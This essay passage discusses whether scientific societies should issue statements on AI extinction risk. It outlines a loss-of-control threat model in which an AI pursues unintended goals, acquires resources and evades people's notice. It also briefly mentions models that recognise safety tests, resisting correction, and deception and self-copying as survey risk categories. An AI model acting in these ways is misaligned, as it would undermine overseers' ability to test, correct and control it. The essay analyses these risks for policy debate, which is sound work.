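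### What each discipline knows at first hand

Societies and academies are the obvious candidates, but none of them has first-hand knowledge of the whole problem. For people to lose control of AI with disastrous results, four things would probably have to happen:

1. Developers build a system that is more capable than people at many important tasks.
2. The system pursues goals that differ from what people wanted.
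3. It gains access to the computers, money or machines it would need to do great harm.
4. People fail to notice or stop it in time.

Mathematicians can judge part of the first step better than almost anyone. Their testimony matters to the rest of the argument because many people doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to be dangerous. But a program can prove theorems without pursuing any goal outside mathematics, so the results of 2026 are little evidence about the second step. Computer scientists who test trained models know more about that step, though AI companies' own staff see models and incidents that outsiders do not. Experts in computer security and biology can assess much of the third step. Economists and political scientists study the subject of the fourth, which depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure.

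A mathematical society that warned of extinction from AI would be speaking mostly outside its field. A computing society would have expertise in more of the argument for that warning, but not all of it. National academies come closest to covering the whole argument because they can appoint a panel from several disciplines, although the Royal Society would have to bring in social scientists, perhaps from the British Academy.

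A society also needs some authority from its members. Judging by AAAI's 2025 survey, most members would disagree if its council called for a halt to research. A ballot would settle the matter better. Many members work for AI companies, so the society could publish separate totals for industry and universities and let readers decide how much the difference matters.

### How far experts agree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, is the largest recent attempt to compare the dangers of AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 79 per cent completed all three rounds. From a list of 24 risks,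 each expert rated only those they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by 2030.

If companies and governments took no extra measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The figures for some of them were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no extra measures | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
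|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that people did not intend | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy, so these alarming numbers are not estimates of extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The categories also overlap, so the chances should not be added together.

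The survey's respondents were probably more worried about AI than experts in general. Of the 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, particularly for subjects with no past cases to count, such as misaligned AI, and anonymous discussion over three rounds did not remove this disagreement.

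The experts agreed more about who should act. They gave the companies that develop general-purpose AI and the governments and regulators that oversee it high or primary responsibility for nearly every risk, and ordinary users much less. A scientific body would therefore have more support for saying who should deal with the danger than for quantifying it. But the researchers describe disagreements about responsibility as mostly moral, so even broad agreement about who is responsible is not a scientific finding.

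Surveys that ask directly about extinction give lower figures and have caused more argument. The best known, from 2023, collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, notes in its *FAQ* that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5 per cent and the other produced 10 per cent.

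That answers a worry about the exact wording, but not the objection of Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited, and that Dietterich declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. Only about one in seven took part. If people who share his view were more likely to decline, the median is too high, and asking the question in four ways would not reveal this bias.

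Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London, which started from a different set of concerns, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that existential danger does not worry them much. Both results can be true, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent when asked for a number and still name other problems first when asked what matters. The AAAI survey found the same pattern.

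Survey results can depend even more on who answers than on what they are asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their mean answer was already 50.5 per cent before the event began. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and AI had also advanced since 2023. Researchers still lack a comparable survey from after the breakthroughs of 2026. In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still relied on the 2023 survey for human researchers' answers when it compared them with those of 241 AI models.

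Individual estimates of AI risk measure different things, so an academy could not meaningfully average them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes very badly wrong for civilisation. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development.

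The proposal for an international agreement claims "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. The surveys support the narrower claim that many researchers take extinction seriously. Respondents typically estimate its probability at several per cent, and nobody has shown that any of these estimates is well calibrated.

### Speaking now or waiting

Ben Green argued for the mathematicians' letter on the grounds that people outside the companies can judge AI's progress for themselves. This also gives an academy a reason to speak, even if its members disagree about probabilities. Van Rooij's worry about industry money is an objection to this, because a panel on AI would need computer scientists, and many of them have company funding or hope for it. Excluding them all would deprive the panel of too much knowledge, as the loss of Terence Tao's signature suggests. An academy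 could instead publish every panel member's interests and ensure that most members have no such ties.

Critics such as Dietterich see the unsettled probabilities as a reason to hold back. If the way researchers ask a question can produce a frightening number, an institution that repeats the number makes it seem more reliable than it is. Saeri and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from uncertain estimates and call for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay". Their objection to delay has some force, because nobody will ever collect statistics on human extinction in the way doctors counted deaths from smoking while they argued about the cause. A body that waits for that kind of proof has in effect decided never to speak. It can still wait for better evidence of other kinds, such as tests of whether models resist correction, and it could announce in advance which results would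 change its position, which the AAAI panel of 2009 failed to do.

People could also interpret silence about AI as reassurance, as Charles Schwartz feared they would interpret physicists' silence on Vietnam as consent. A university with a neutrality policy largely avoids this problem, but an academy that has already reported on AI in biotechnology, work and cybersecurity does not, because readers may assume that it also looked at loss of control and found little to worry about. The academy could prevent this misunderstanding with little effort by publishing a short notice that it has not assessed loss of control.

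FIRE's worry that official positions discourage dissent also applies to scientific societies. In a small field like AI safety, a young researcher who doubted the official position, or thought it too mild, might worry about grants and jobs. A cautious society could borrow from the Delphi study by collecting its members' estimates anonymously and publishing the full spread, so that the result would include doubters' estimates and not only the majority view.

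The last major worry is party politics, which Matthew Burgess partly blames for lost trust in climate science. AI showed signs of becoming a partisan issue too in September 2026. After an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning and Amodei asked the industry to slow down, the investor and Trump ally David Sacks called this a "doomer psyop". *Three AI's Reveal Why AI Could End Humanity* (Shalev, 2026) also describes a Trump post that called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The subject became political even though no academy had taken a position on it.

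Speaking could still do harm. A US academy that warned of extinction in October 2026 would have appeared to contradict the president, who had ordered officials a few months earlier to consider cutting the US National Academies' funding. The Royal Society faced no such threat. An American body could have defended an assessment of particular evidence more easily than a declaration of emergency, because critics of the assessment would have had to dispute its findings.

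### Three specimen statements

Most of these arguments apply to some statements about AI much more than to others. Suppose a society of computer scientists is considering three texts:

1. "Some AI models can recognise a safety test, which makes tests before release less reliable."
2. "Reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority."
3. "Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence."

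The first statement is a finding. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 described the evidence for it, other researchers can repeat the tests, and the subject is within the society's field. The only value judgement is the choice to publicise this finding rather than a more comforting one. The society could adopt the statement without a vote of its members, as long as the text named the models and dates, since such findings go out of date quickly.

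The second is a warning. The surveys show that many researchers would agree with it, but they don't establish how large the risk is. The society's members understand how models behave better than they understand wars or pandemics, so they have no special ability to rank these dangers. The word "should" also requires a judgement about how people ought to use limited money and attention. That judgement is modest, though, because a person can want someone to work on preventing extinction without thinking it likely.

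The third is a policy recommendation, which evidence about AI cannot support on its own. It also depends on what the ban would cost, whether inspectors could detect cheating and whether rival countries would comply. According to the proposal for an international agreement, halting the race would need "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Lawyers, economists and arms-control experts know more about such coordination than programmers do.

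A calculation with invented numbers shows why people can agree on the warning while rejecting the ban. Count the harm of extinction as 100 units, and let *p* be the chance that AI causes it. Suppose that making the risk a priority costs 0.01 units and removes a tenth of the danger. This is worthwhile if

*p* × 100 × 0.1 > 0.01, or *p* > 0.1 per cent.

Suppose that a ban costs 2 units in lost medicines and wealth, and removes half the danger. It is worthwhile if

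*p* × 100 × 0.5 > 2, or *p* > 4 per cent.

Somebody who puts the risk at 1 per cent should therefore support the warning and oppose the ban, while somebody at 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey, should support both, though the ban only just. If some countries ignored the ban, so that it removed only a twentieth of the danger, the threshold for supporting it would rise to 40 per cent. If one also counted the people who would never be born, and put the harm at 1,000 units, the threshold for the original ban would fall to 0.4 per cent. Computer scientists may be able to narrow the range for *p*, but they have no special authority to decide whether the harm should be put at 100 or 1,000 units.

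A society could still recommend a ban, as the physicists' council did when it opposed early deployment of missile defence. It would need to hold a vote of its members, get help from other disciplines and openly state the values behind the recommendation. Under any of the three policies, a university could not adopt any of these texts in its own name, although its professors could sign them all.

### AI beside the four earlier cases

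AI risk resembles each of the earlier dangers in some way. Scientists are warning of a disaster that has not happened, as they did with recombinant DNA in 1974. The financial interests resemble those in tobacco, though AI companies' leaders admit the danger more readily than tobacco companies' leaders did. The people giving the warning mostly cannot carry out what they ask for, as was also true of nuclear weapons and climate change. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA could carry out their own request, which was also the clearest.

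| | Nuclear weapons | Tobacco | Recombinant DNA | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Strong on what the weapons could do, weak on policy | Strong by 1964 | Weak on the size of the danger, strong on working under rules | Strong on the human cause by 2007 | Many take extinction seriously, but estimates of its probability vary enormously |
| Harm already observed | None before August 1945, then two destroyed cities | Many thousands of deaths | None | Little in 1979, measurable warming by 2007 | Lesser harms, but no disaster from loss of control |
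| Conflict of interest | Scientists depended on the government for money and clearances | The American Medical Association took cigarette companies' money | Scientists wrote rules for their own work, but also gave up experiments | Some petroleum geologists depended on the oil business, and critics accused climate scientists of chasing grants | Companies employ or fund many experts, and universities own shares in them |
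| Specific request | Sometimes, as with the 1945 atomic energy bill | Seven suggested measures in Britain | Two named types of experiment | Usually general cuts in emissions | Anything from giving the risk priority to banning superintelligence |
| Power to act | Governments | Governments, manufacturers and smokers | The scientists and their main funder | Governments, companies and consumers worldwide | A few companies and the governments that could regulate them |
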